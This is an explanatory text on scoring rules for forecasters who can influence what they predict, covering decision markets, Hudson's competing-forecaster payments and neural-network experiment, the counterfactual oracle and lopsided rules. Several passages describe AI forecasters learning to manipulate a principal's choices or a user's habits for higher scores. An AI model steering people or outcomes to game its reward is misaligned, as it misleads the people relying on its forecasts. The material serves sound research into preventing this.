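Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts when the principal always takes the action with the best forecast. Their example, in which action 1 has a 0.5 chance of success and action 2 has a 0.25 chance, comes close to proving this. To make the forecaster report the chosen action's chance accurately, the rule must be strictly proper, so the curve G of honest expected scores is strictly convex. If the rule is also symmetric, G(0.25) equals G(0.75). Since 0.5 is halfway between 0.25 and 0.75, G(0.5) must be lower than both, so the forecaster prefers that the principal take action 2.

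An asymmetric rule avoids this problem if the principal's aims are simple. Under the Brier score with a bonus of 1 for success, the forecaster expects 0.25 from action 1 and 0.0625 from action 2, so she prefers action 1, as the principal does. But the rule's designer must specify in advance how good each outcome is, which is easy for success and failure but very hard for everything that might follow from a government policy. Hudson insists on symmetric rules because of this difficulty, and raises the same objection to a scheme by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) that pays the forecaster in proportion to the principal's resulting utility.

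In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster lied only about the action that the principal did not take. Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result about ordinary scoring rules, which pay the forecaster according to her forecast for the action taken and the outcome that follows. If the principal's decisions can depend on the forecasts in any way, the forecaster may do best to lie about the action he does take.

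Suppose action 1 succeeds with chance 0.9 and action 2 with chance 0.5, and the principal takes action 1 only if the forecast for it is exactly 0.8. An honest forecaster reports 0.9, gets action 2 and expects a score of −0.25. If she reports 0.8, she gets action 1 and expects −0.09 − 0.01 = −0.10. The general proof uses the same construction and needs only two outcome distributions, one harder to predict than the other, and a wrong forecast of the easier one that still scores better than an accurate forecast of the harder one. Some randomness in the decision does not remove the incentive to misreport. If the principal takes the action this rule favours three times in four and the other one otherwise, the forecaster expects −0.21 from an honest report and about −0.14 from the false one.

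Few principals behave like this, although an investment committee that dismisses any forecast above 0.85 as salesmanship comes close. The theorem shows that no ordinary rule is safe for every decision procedure, but some rule may still be safe for a particular procedure. Boeken and colleagues also propose remedies, such as paying forecasters based only on an estimate of the forecast error.

### Choosing at random

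Chen, Kash and colleagues described another solution in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The principal gives every action some chance of selection and divides the forecaster's score by the chance that the selected action had. An action with a 0.1 chance therefore counts ten times as much when he takes it, which offsets how rarely he takes it. The forecaster's expected score is the sum of her expected scores for all the actions, whichever one the principal favours.

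In the first example, suppose that the principal takes the action with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375. If she reports 0.2 for action 1, action 2 has the higher forecast, but her expected score for action 1 falls by (0.3)² = 0.09 and her expected score for action 2 stays the same. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that she does not need to know the probabilities of the actions, so long as she trusts that none of them is zero.

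To keep the forecaster honest, the principal must sometimes take actions that he knows to be bad. The hospital, for example, would have to withhold extra care from some patients at random. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Making the probabilities tiny does not help when the forecaster is an AI system in training, because an action with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never appear in the data.

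### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal lets the principal always take the best action. He asks two forecasters for conditional forecasts and pays each of them the difference between her score and her rival's:

payment to forecaster 1 = s(p₁, y) − s(p₂, y)

Here s is any symmetric, strictly proper rule, p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the action he took, and y is the result. With more than two forecasters, he subtracts the average of the others' scores from each forecaster's score. The payments always add up to zero.

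The split of the expected score into outcome uncertainty and forecast error shows what this does. Both forecasters face the same outcome, so the same uncertainty enters both scores and disappears from the difference:

expected payment to forecaster 1 = (forecast error of 2) − (forecast error of 1)

Under the Brier score this is (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)². If both know q and report it, each expects zero whether q is 0.5 or 0.99, so neither gains from making the outcome more predictable or less predictable. This holds however a forecaster influences the outcome, so it would also apply to the employee who can sabotage her project, provided her rival knew about the sabotage.

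The principal still needs a way to decide when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the principal believes whichever forecast he prefers for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only her own reports. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action he would have chosen if he had known the true chances, and every forecaster is accurate about that action. His preferences can be any consistent ranking of outcome distributions, and the scoring rule doesn't have to include them.

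The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true chances. When there are two forecasters, either can guarantee herself zero by copying the other. Since the payments add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in any equilibrium. The proof then only needs to show that whenever the reports would mislead the principal, one of them could expect to earn more than zero.

Suppose first that the forecasters make some action look better than the best action really is. In Othman and Sandholm's example, both might report 0.6 for action 2, whose real chance is 0.25. The principal takes action 2. If either forecaster switched to the honest 0.25, the principal would still take action 2 because he would believe the other's 0.6. The forecaster who switched would gain (0.35)², or about 0.12, so the original reports were not an equilibrium.

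Suppose instead that one of them understates the best action, reporting 0.2 for action 1, while the other reports the true 0.5. No other action looks better, so the principal takes action 1, and the honest forecaster expects to gain (0.3)² = 0.09. The lie that worked for a single forecaster therefore no longer works. If both forecasters reported 0.2, each would expect zero and could do better by reporting 0.5.

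A principal may be reluctant to ignore the more pessimistic forecaster every time. Hudson shows that a principal who maximises expected utility can average the two forecasts instead, but averaging can fail with three forecasters. Suppose action 1 succeeds with chance 0.7 and action 2 with chance 0.6, and all three forecasters report zero for action 1 and 0.6 for action 2. If one of them changes her reports as far as she can, to 1 for action 1 and zero for action 2, the averages become 0.33 and 0.40. The principal still takes action 2, so no forecaster can expose the error alone, though two acting together could.

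#### Forecasts for the actions not taken

The mechanism gives forecasters no reason to lie about the other actions, but little reason to be accurate about them, because a rival can punish only large errors. Suppose one forecaster gives action 2 a chance of 0.05 when the real chance is 0.25. Under the log score, a rival can report slightly more than 0.5 for action 2, so that the principal tries it. The rival's own forecast error is then about 0.13, against 0.23 for the first forecaster, so the rival gains from the test. She could gain this way against any forecast below about 0.08. Under the Brier score she could never gain this way in this example, because her error would be slightly more than 0.0625, and even a forecast of zero has an error of only 0.0625.

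A principal who wants accurate forecasts for several actions can choose among them at random. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, Hudson's requires randomness only over actions the principal would be willing to take, so the principal can exclude a disastrous one. The principal could also always take an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. In theory that makes them honest about everything, but if their forecasts contain even slight errors, the principal ends up choosing almost at random.

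The diner can search a long list of actions with few comparisons. If there are 1,024 possible meals, he can split the list in half, ask the forecasters what would follow if he continued the search within each half, and keep the better half. Repeating this leaves one meal after ten comparisons. The forecasters have no reason to distort their forecasts in the early rounds, because each expects to earn zero in the later ones whichever half he keeps. Hudson also suggests a shortcut in which the diner asks a forecaster which meal he will end up choosing, then compares that meal with all the rest together.

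#### Only this form works

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only rules of this form can give the guarantee to principals with any consistent preferences. These rules can vary only by adding a payment that depends on the other forecasters' reports and that a forecaster cannot change through her own report. Hudson concludes that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build it in. The result does not cover the asymmetric bonus for success, or a principal who sometimes takes inferior actions at random.

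### Hudson's experiment

Hudson tested the mechanism on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A fixed, randomly generated network computed the true probabilities of the outcomes from a description of the situation and an action. A simulated principal with random preferences then chose an action based on the conditional forecasts, and was more likely to choose actions whose forecasts better matched its preferences.

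Hudson trained the forecasting networks on the log score and let the gradient flow through the principal's decision. Unlike ordinary training, this rewarded each network for changing which action the principal took, so Hudson created the incentive deliberately.

Without competition, the networks became the most accurate of all about the actions the principal took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The principal's utility levelled off earlier, and at a lower level, than with competition. Hudson explains that the errors were self-reinforcing. The worse a network's forecast for an action, the more it gained by keeping the principal away from that action, and it had less incentive to correct a forecast if the correction would make him choose the action.

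Hudson set up the competition in two ways. In one, a network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off some of the network's units, a standard technique called dropout, produced two different forecasts that competed with each other. In both setups, accuracy rose for the chosen actions and for all actions together, and the principal's utility kept rising after it had levelled off in the networks without competition.

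The first arrangement, competition against an identical copy, works because the gradient through the decision multiplies the change in the principal's choice by the network's score for each action. Against an identical copy that score is always zero, so this part of the gradient is also zero and training only corrects the network's errors. A second experiment, on networks that had already learned to manipulate, supports this explanation, since competition against an identical copy had about the same effect as removing the gradient through the decision. Using two different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the gradient did, and gave the principal higher utility, but its advantage over the identical copy was not statistically significant. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to have the principal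 take the disputed action.

The results held when Hudson switched to the Brier scoring rule, averaged the forecasts, used more than two forecasters, or first trained the networks on historical data. They are good evidence that the payment removes an incentive that a learner would otherwise follow. They are weaker evidence about forecasters with different knowledge, because the competing forecasts always came from the same network and no forecaster had a lasting advantage.

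### When one forecaster knows more

Suppose that two forecasters do not know q but estimate it from past cases, one from 20 observations and the other from 5. Each reports the frequency she has seen. The expected squared error of a frequency based on n observations is q(1 − q)/n, so under the Brier score the better-informed forecaster expects to lead by

q(1 − q)/5 − q(1 − q)/20 = 0.15 q(1 − q)

The outcome uncertainty reappears with the opposite sign. She expects a lead of 0.0375 when q is 0.5, 0.0135 when it is 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain. She therefore gains from a less predictable outcome, because her knowledge matters more. Her rival loses whatever she gains, so the rival still prefers predictable outcomes. Both incentives are 15 per cent as strong as a single forecaster's under the plain Brier score. If she had 2,000 observations and her rival had 500, they would be 0.15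 per cent as strong.

An incentive this weak may not be worth acting on. Suppose the principal averages the forecasts and has to choose between an action with a 0.5 chance of success and one with a 0.9 chance. The better-informed forecaster would like him to take the first, and might report zero for the second to lower its average. If he then takes the first action, her expected lead grows by 0.024. If he takes the second anyway, it falls by about 0.81. She would have to be more than 97 per cent sure that her report would change his choice before trying it.

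Believing the more optimistic forecaster prevents a forecaster from making an action look worse than it is, but it favours overestimates when forecasters make errors. With five observations and a true chance of 0.25, a forecaster sees a frequency of 0.6 or more about one time in ten. If there are eight such actions, there is about a 58 per cent chance that at least one looks that good to her. The principal would then often pass over a better action whose chance is 0.5, because he believes whichever forecast errs most in an action's favour. The theorem avoids this by assuming that everyone knows the true chances, and Hudson leaves the case of unequal information open.

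If the rival is so ignorant that she reports 0.5 for everything, her Brier loss is always 0.25. Because this is a constant, the original incentive returns in full. A forecaster who knows q then expects 0.25 − q(1 − q), so she gains 0.0625 by steering the principal from action 1 to action 2, the same gain as without a rival. When the two know different amounts, the forecaster expects the highest payment for the outcomes her rival forecasts worst, which can be predictable or unpredictable.

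The most serious inequality is in the rewards for interfering with the outcome. Suppose the employee with the Friday deadline is now paid £1,000 times the gap between her Brier score and a colleague's, and the colleague has forecast a 0.7 chance that the project will be ready. If she works late and reports 1, she earns £90, less than the £150 a late night costs her. If she leaves out the crucial part and reports 0, she earns £490. When she forecast alone, sabotage raised her expected bonus by £210.

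The colleague's forecast would protect the company if the colleague knew what she was planning, because both would then report zero and earn nothing. Two copies of one AI system that see the same information might know each other's plans, and Hudson worries less about unequal knowledge when both forecasters are in the same model. Two firms competing for the same client have a strong incentive to hide such plans from each other.

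### Scoring against an earlier forecast

Some prediction markets score each forecast against a fixed rival, the forecast it replaces. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this method, which Wang and Pfeiffer describe. The market always has a current forecast, which anyone may replace. When the result is known, each forecaster receives the score of her forecast minus the score of the one she replaced. Because the market pays only for improvements, it does not pay twice for the same information. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017) quotes a 2010 statement that companies including Microsoft and Yahoo! have used the version based on the log score.

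Ban and colleagues note that a forecaster's best report is the same as under the plain rule, because she has no influence over the score of the forecast she replaces. McCarthy makes the same assumption, but it fails if she can affect the event. She cannot change the old forecast, but she can then influence its score.

Suppose the current forecast gives a project a 0.9 chance of success. The table shows the score a forecaster expects if she makes the chance of success q and reports it accurately.

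| Chance of success she brings about | Plain log score | Log score against 0.9 | Plain Brier score | Brier score against 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.303 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.511 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.01 |

Plain scoring rules reward certain success and certain failure equally. But when a forecaster's logarithmic score is measured against a reference forecast that gives success a 0.9 chance, causing failure and forecasting it scores ln 10, or 2.303, while causing success and forecasting it scores only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. Even turning a likely success into a coin toss raises her expected score, although it makes the outcome much less predictable. If she attempts sabotage that works 95 per cent of the time and reports a 0.05 chance of success, her expected score is 1.99.

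Under the Brier score, the expected payment for accurately reporting a probability q against a reference r is (q − r)². The forecaster therefore gains by moving the event's probability away from r, and her reward is largest at 0 or 1, whichever is farther from r. Under the log score, the expected payment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from r, which also grows as q moves away from r. Each plain score equals the score against a reference of 0.5 minus a constant, so it rewards the forecaster for moving the probability away from 0.5, which makes the outcome more predictable.

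No other choice of reference forecast removes the incentive. Subtracting the score of a fixed forecast r is the same as subtracting the tangent at r from the curve of honest scores, which tilts the curve but doesn't flatten it. Under every strictly proper rule, the difference is zero at r and positive everywhere else.

Earlier forecasters pay most of the saboteur's reward. Suppose the market opens at 0.5, an honest forecaster moves it to 0.9, and a second forecaster arranges a failure and moves it to zero. The first loses 1.609 and the second gains 2.303, so the operator pays 0.693 in total. If the second forecaster had made success certain instead, the first would have gained 0.588 and the second 0.105. The operator would still have paid 0.693, so the operator can't tell from the total whether anyone has interfered.

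A fixed reference can also bring back false reports about an untaken action. Suppose the market's current forecasts for Othman and Sandholm's two actions are 0.5 for action 1, which is right, and 0.45 for action 2, which is too high. The last forecaster knows that action 2 succeeds with probability 0.25. If she corrects only that forecast, the principal takes action 1 and she earns nothing. If she also lowers action 1 to 0.2, he takes action 2 and she earns (0.45 − 0.25)², or 0.04. If someone could forecast after her, that person could restore the 0.5 and earn 0.09. Wang and Pfeiffer's market for decisions removes the incentive to misreport with the same random selection that Chen and colleagues use, but a trader who can sabotage the selected action still has a reason to do so.

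A forecaster who speaks more than once might also try to make the reference worse to collect a larger payment for correcting it later. If nobody else speaks or acts in between, she gains nothing, because her two payments add up to the payment for moving directly to her final forecast. Ban and colleagues prove that honesty is also best in their model, where the expert receives fresh information in every period and the public knows how good her information is. But they also construct a case in which she should hide the truth in her first forecast, because the market has its own signal and there is an even chance that combining it with hers would reveal the exact answer before she speaks again.

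## Changing what is scored

Subtracting a rival's score works because both forecasters face the same outcome uncertainty, which cancels. A principal with only one forecaster must either remove that uncertainty another way or leave it in the payment and ensure that the forecaster gains only by bringing about outcomes the principal wants.

### Scoring the forecast error alone

The expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Boeken and colleagues propose that the principal estimate the first term, the outcome uncertainty, from the results and subtract it from the loss. The remaining loss is, on average, the forecast error (p − q)², so a forecaster who is already accurate gains nothing by making the event more predictable.

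Suppose a hospital gives k similar patients the same treatment. The forecaster gives each patient a chance p of recovering, and a share r of them recover. For the Brier score the formula is

estimated forecast error = (r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(k − 1)

If the hospital uses several treatments, it applies the formula to each one and averages the results, weighted by the number of patients.

If 7 of 10 patients recover, r is 0.7 and the last term is 0.21/9, or 0.0233. Subtracting r(1 − r) × k/(k − 1), an estimate of the outcome uncertainty, from the average Brier loss gives the same figures.

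| Forecast | Average Brier loss | Estimated outcome uncertainty | Estimated forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2100 | 0.2333 | −0.0233 |
| 0.9 | 0.2500 | 0.2333 | 0.0167 |

The two forecasts' scores are still 0.04 apart after the subtraction, so the forecaster has as much reason to be honest as before. The corrected score can be negative because it is only an estimate of the squared error. By luck, r will usually differ a little from the true chance q, which adds q(1 − q)/k to (r − p)² on average. The correction subtracts the same amount on average, so an accurate forecaster's score averages zero over many groups, whether q is 0.5 or 0.99.

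A principal who used (r − p)² without the correction would leave in the extra q(1 − q)/k, a smaller version of the original reward for predictability. With groups of two patients, half of the original reward would remain. Boeken and colleagues simulated groups of 2 to 46 cases, comparing a correct forecast with one that was 0.2 too high. The uncorrected estimate was biased in small groups, but the bias shrank as the groups grew. The corrected estimate was unbiased at every size.

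Boeken and colleagues prove that if an accurate forecast exists, only accurate forecasts achieve the best expected result, even when the forecast itself affects the event. The forecaster who did best by publishing 0.85, which made the true chance 0.745, would now do best by publishing the accurate 0.70. A forecaster with several fixed points would be indifferent between them because they all have zero error. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecaster would no longer gain by understating the better action, but she would not lose by it either. Unlike Chan's auditor, the principal does not need to know the chance in advance, because he learns enough about it from the results.

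A similar formula works for quantities. The bus manager expected a CRPS loss of 5.64 when the standard deviation of journey times was ten minutes and 0.56 when it was one minute. Half the average difference between pairs of actual journey times has the same expected value in each case. If the company subtracts it from her loss, she expects a score of zero in both cases and has no reason to make drivers wait at stops.

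### Why one result is not enough

The formula divides by k − 1, so it is undefined for a single patient. No other formula based on one yes/no result can average to the outcome uncertainty q(1 − q) for every q. An estimate that equals u for yes and v for no has the average qu + (1 − q)v, which is a straight line in q, while q(1 − q) is a curve. With two patients, the principal can check whether their results differ, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). If he counts half a point when they differ and nothing otherwise, the average is q(1 − q).

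This is also why the earlier proof that every strictly proper rule rewards predictability doesn't apply to the method. That proof relied on a fixed report's expected score being linear in q, which is true of any score based on one result.

The method therefore suits patients, loans and bus journeys, but not an election or the employee's Friday project. A principal who pooled unrelated events that received the same forecast would be measuring something close to Murphy's reliability term, which ignores how well a forecaster tells one case from another. The meteorologist who separated wet days from dry ones had a reliability loss of 0.01, while someone who forecast the overall frequency of 0.4 every morning would have a reliability loss of zero.

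Even with properly matched cases, subtracting the uncertainty has a drawback for the principal. Under a plain score, a forecaster gains equally from looking at the covered coin and from turning it over to match a list. If her payment no longer depends on how uncertain the outcome is, given what she knows, she gains from neither. She still has a reason to find out the group's chance of recovery, but little reason to find out which patients in it will recover.

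### The rewards that survive

A forecaster usually has to estimate q. If she reports the frequency in n earlier results, her expected forecast error is q(1 − q)/n, as with the two unequally informed forecasters, so outcome uncertainty still affects her score. With q = 0.7 and 20 observations, her expected error is 0.0105, which she could reduce to zero by making the event certain. Under the plain Brier score, her expected loss would be 0.21 + 0.0105 = 0.2205, so subtracting the uncertainty makes the reward for certainty 21 times smaller. The reward shrinks further as she observes more results.

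This remaining reward is partly a feature of the Brier score. Under the log score, the expected divergence is about 1/(2n) for any chance q that is not close to 0 or 1, provided that n is fairly large. But the log score has no exact counterpart of the correction, because the average of any payment based on k yes/no results is a polynomial in q, and Shannon entropy is not a polynomial.

A forecaster who can coordinate the results has a larger opportunity to lower the estimated error. This error is the average, over all pairs of cases, of the product of the two misses, where a miss is the result minus the forecast. If the results are independent, as the proof assumes, it averages (q − p)². If a high result in one case goes with a low result in another, it averages less. For example, a manager might forecast 0.5 for each of ten projects that individually look like coin tosses, then make sure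 that exactly five succeed. Because the total is fixed, her estimated error is −0.25/9, or about −0.028, every time, while an honest forecaster of ten independent projects averages zero.

Under the plain Brier score, a forecaster who has already submitted 0.7 wants to make the event certain. If she is scored only on the gap between her forecast and the event's true chance, she wants that chance to be exactly 0.7. If it is 0.9, she gains by lowering it towards 0.7, which makes the event less predictable.

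Selecting among models can also favour those that face unpredictable events. When a model correctly forecasts an event that is certain, its estimated error is exactly zero. For groups of ten cases with a chance of 0.7, an honest forecaster's estimated error is below zero about 70 per cent of the time, and less frequent but larger positive values bring the average back to zero. A procedure that keeps the models with the lowest estimated error in the latest round would therefore more often keep one that faced uncertain events.

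### Scoring only answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke keeps an ordinary proper scoring rule but changes which answers count. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks the oracle about a measurable quantity, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives its answer.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to erase the answer.
3. If the draw does not erase it, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
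4. If the draw does erase it, nobody ever reads it. An automated system stores the answer, waits for the true figure and pays the oracle its score.

If an answer is erased with probability e, the oracle's expected reward is e times its expected score in the erased cases. Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so it cannot affect the event, and McCarthy's assumption holds whenever the oracle is rewarded. The oracle's best answer is therefore the expected figure if nobody reads it.

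This prevents a forecast from affecting the event through its readers, but the forecaster may still be able to affect it in other ways. Suppose the employee seals her forecast for the Friday project, and the company scores one sealed forecast in ten. Leaving out the crucial part now raises her expected bonus by £21 instead of £210, but she loses nothing by doing it, so she still does it. She would no longer accept a late night that she would pay £150 to avoid. Scoring fewer forecasts reduces the reward for interference, but it reduces the reward for honesty by the same factor.

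Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee also requires an automated judge that nobody can manipulate and a draw that the oracle cannot influence. Under the Brier score, every erased answer earns zero or less, so the oracle would have an incentive to be read. If the operators add a large constant to the score, it would have an incentive to be erased.

For an oracle that already knows the answers, any positive chance of erasure is enough in theory. A system that is still learning needs many more erased cases, because it gets no feedback from the others. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Each erasure also leaves someone without a forecast. A flood agency would have to withhold some of its forecasts, and a doctor who asked whether a treatment works would have to give it to patients in the erased cases to get a result to score.

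After an erasure, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could foresee this, and it would then predict what happens when people read the second oracle's forecast. If the operators always asked again about the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the first oracle would answer nearly 7.8.

#### Accurate about another world

The most common complaint about the counterfactual oracle is that its answers are inaccurate for the people who read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody read the forecasts. Its error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. The network learned to forecast the profit each company would make if nobody read the forecast, but the actual profit after publication is 1.3 times as high. If each company comes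 up equally often, the mean squared error on published answers settles at about 19, which is a root-mean-square error of more than 4.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. In the epidemic where no published forecast can be accurate, the counterfactual oracle would forecast that a wave is certain, which is what the government needs to know before it acts. An investor who reads that a company will earn 6 wants to know what it will earn now that everyone else has read the same forecast, and the oracle's scoring doesn't reward it for predicting that. In effect, an unread answer is a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts on it, and it doesn't cover other cases.

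Oesterheld and colleagues agree that an oracle would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all. But although the counterfactual oracle's reward gives it no incentive to manipulate, it often fails their test of honesty, which requires the published forecast to be accurate.

The answers people read can also influence the erased cases indirectly. Suppose a woman asks her assistant each day whether she will cycle or drive, but gets no answer one day in ten, and the developers score the assistant only on those days. She still has the habits she formed by following its answers on the other nine. An assistant that made her more regular on those nine days would score better on the tenth. Armstrong and O'Rourke end each episode with a shutdown, which removes this reward for an oracle that cares only about the current episode. The reward remains if a developer compares several assistants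 over a year and keeps the one with the best score.

### Rules that favour the wanted outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how a lopsided scoring rule can be useful. Suppose an oracle must name the candidate most likely to win an election and state her probability of winning, and the three candidates' chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under the Brier score, an oracle that states the probability honestly expects to score −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16 for these candidates respectively, so it would name the one least likely to win, because her defeat is the easiest to forecast. If the expected score for an honest probability is instead G(q) = q², which is increasing and convex, the expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and the oracle names the favourite.

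The same device can give a forecaster who influences events a reason to prefer one outcome. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, start from markets where traders could profit from a terrorist attack or from sabotaging their own company's product. They work out which proper scoring rules never reward an action that harms whoever asked for the forecast.

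When the principal wants "yes" on a yes/no event, the honest expected score G(q) must never fall as q rises. Otherwise, the forecaster could gain by making "yes" less likely. The Brier score with a bonus of 1 for "yes", which earlier broke the tie between two fixed points, meets this condition.

The employee's bonus was £1,000 times one plus her Brier score. Suppose the company adds a payment of b pounds if the project is ready. When the chance that it will be ready is 0.7, sabotage raises her expected bonus from the score by £210 but costs her 0.7b in expected payment, so a payment above £300 deters it. When the chance is 0.1, sabotage gains her £90 and costs her only 0.1b, so the payment must exceed £900. Only a payment of £1,000 or more is enough whatever the chance, q. At exactly £1,000, her expected total bonus is £1,000 × (1 + q²), which always increases with q. She would then also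 choose to work late, which is worth £1,850 to her after subtracting the value of the lost evening, compared with £1,490 for doing nothing.

At a chance of 0.7, an honest forecast now costs the company £1,490 instead of £790. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, the principal may have to pay a multiple proportional to n of what he would pay if he did not care about sabotage. In the example, if ten employees could each ruin the project, all ten need a large stake in its success, even if one of them could have supplied the forecast.

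The lopsided rule still rewards certainty, but only certainty of success. Under G(q) = q², the employee's gain per unit of added probability is 2q, which is 1.8 at a chance of 0.9 and only 0.2 at a chance of 0.1. If she works on several projects, she will put her effort into those already likely to succeed, even if the company would prefer her to rescue one that is in trouble.

#### Three or more outcomes

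With more than two possible outcomes, a principal has to value each one, and he can no longer both fully protect himself and get a complete forecast. Suppose a project that is ready on time is worth 100, a late one 50 and a cancelled one nothing. A certain delay is worth 50, and so is an even chance of readiness or cancellation. To fully protect the principal, honest forecasts of these two situations must have the same expected score. If one scored higher, the forecaster could find a situation close to it that scored almost as well but was worth slightly less than 50. She would then gain by moving the project there from the lower-scoring situation, at the principal's expense.

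Any mixture of the two situations is also worth 50, so a completely safe rule must give it the same expected score. But a strictly proper rule gives the mixture a lower expected score, because its honest-score curve is strictly convex. So no strictly proper rule can be completely safe in this sense once there are three outcomes with different values. The principal can instead ask for the project's expected value and score that, but then the forecaster has no reason to say whether a value of 50 means a delay or a gamble.

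Shi and colleagues also consider principals whose preferences are uncertain and forecasters who can take only certain actions. The limit on actions matters in practice because a company that knows its employees cannot cause a particular disaster does not have to pay them to avoid causing it.

### Exponential rules

A lopsided rule can also reduce misreporting. For a forecaster who influences the event by publishing, the gap between her best report and the resulting chance is

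p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

where G′ is the slope of the honest-score curve and G″ measures how sharply it bends. Under the Brier score the ratio G′/G″ is p − 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues choose a curve for which the ratio is small everywhere. For the exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, it is 1/K at every p, so if the response function's slope never exceeds L in size, the gap is at most L/K.

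In the example with f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, a rule with K = 30 lowers the best report from 0.85 to 0.714, and the resulting chance is 0.704. A principal can make the gap for a yes/no event as small as he likes by increasing K.

The forecaster is then nearly honest, but she still prefers a higher p because it raises her expected score. Among several fixed points, she picks the highest. For the bank whose fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, this rule would lead her towards a run. If the principal reverses it, so that the score rises as a run becomes less likely, her best report with K = 30 is about 0.083, and the chance of a run is about 0.094. This is a large improvement on the plain Brier score, which led her to announce that a run was certain, but the principal has to know which outcome he wants before he picks the rule.

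The drawback is that the stakes become extremely uneven. The expected score a forecaster loses by a small misreport is proportional to G″, which for the exponential curve grows by a factor of e^K as p goes from 0 to 1. With K = 30, the same small misreport loses her about 26 billion times as much at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.1. Under the reversed rule for the bank, she has a strong reason to be exact when a run is unlikely and almost none when it is likely, which is when depositors most need a good forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues note that an AI model trained this way might be much worse at predicting chances near one half than chances near two thirds. They also prove that every proper rule with such a tight guarantee has stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks, even if only chances between 1/4 and 3/4 are considered.

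Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule makes the gap arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes. When the influence is weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to L. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and contour lines connect forecasts that have the same honest score. The forecaster's influence can push her along a contour as well as across it, and the misreport along the contour can be as large as L times its radius of curvature. A small gap everywhere would require every contour to bend tightly into a tiny loop, but tiny loops around a single lowest point cannot fill the triangle. Under the Brier score, the contours are circles around the even spread, so the bound grows with the distance from it. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so there are no contours to bend.

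### Paying the forecaster by results

If the principal can value the outcomes, he can also stop scoring probabilities and pay the forecaster according to how much the actual outcome is worth to him. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed this in 2020 for a principal who asks for conditional forecasts and takes the action that looks best. In Othman and Sandholm's example, where action 1 succeeds with chance 0.5 and action 2 with chance 0.25, the principal might pay the forecaster 1 for success and nothing for failure. If she steers him to action 2 because its outcome is more predictable, her expected payment falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

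Boeken and colleagues separate two properties of this payment. First, the forecaster wants what the principal wants, however he makes decisions. Second, honest reporting is among her best strategies, provided that he takes the action with the highest forecast value and that her forecast affects the outcome only through his choice. But many dishonest reports do just as well. Her expected payment is 0.5 for any forecast that ranks action 1 first, including one that gives the two actions chances of success of 0.99 and 0.98, so he can take the right action without learning how likely it is to succeed.

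To recover the probability, Boeken and colleagues add a small proper score for the action taken. They first scale the principal's utility and the proper score so that both lie between 0 and 1, then multiply the score by a weight smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. The added score is then too small to make a worse action preferable.

In the example, the difference is 0.25, so suppose the principal sets the weight to 0.2 and uses one plus the Brier score as the proper score.

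| Reports for actions 1 and 2 | Action taken | Expected utility | Weighted proper score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| 0.7 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.642 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1625 | 0.4125 |

The first row has the highest total, and exaggerating action 1's chance now lowers her total by 0.008. Her proper score is still higher when he takes the more predictable action, but the extra 0.0125 is far less than the 0.25 she loses. The limit on the weight is cautious, since in this example steering would not benefit her until the weight reached 4. A principal choosing between two treatments whose success rates might differ by only 0.01 would need a weight below 0.01 to be sure that steering would not benefit the forecaster. She might not bother to get the probability right for so small a reward. The method also does not make her report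 accurate chances for the actions he does not take, and Boeken and colleagues show that no proper rule in this setting can.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a version for cases where success is hard to measure. A funder who wants an oracle to predict which research project will do best could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

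Paying a forecaster for results stops rewarding honesty when people other than the principal react to the forecast. If a bank charges more to applicants who seem likely to default and rewards the forecaster for repaid loans, she does best to announce that nobody will default, just as she would under the Brier score.

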